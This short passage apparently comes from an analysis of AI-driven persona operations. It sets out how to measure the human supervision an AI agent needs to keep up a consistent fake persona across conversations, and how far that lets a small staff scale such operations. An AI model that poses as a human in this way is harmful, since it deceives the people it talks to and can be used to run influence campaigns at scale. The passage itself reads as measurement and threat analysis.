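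Measuring the human hours needed per conversation requires a fixed standard for the conversation, such as ten exchanges over a week in which the persona never contradicts its own history. Researchers could test this with volunteers who know that some of their contacts are AI. They would have to count the time staff spend checking drafts, repairing mistakes and replacing lost accounts. If a person needs ten minutes to hold a conversation and an AI agent still needs eight minutes of human help, the same staff can hold only a quarter more conversations with the agent. If the agent needs just six seconds of help, they can supervise a hundred times as many conversations as they could hold themselves.
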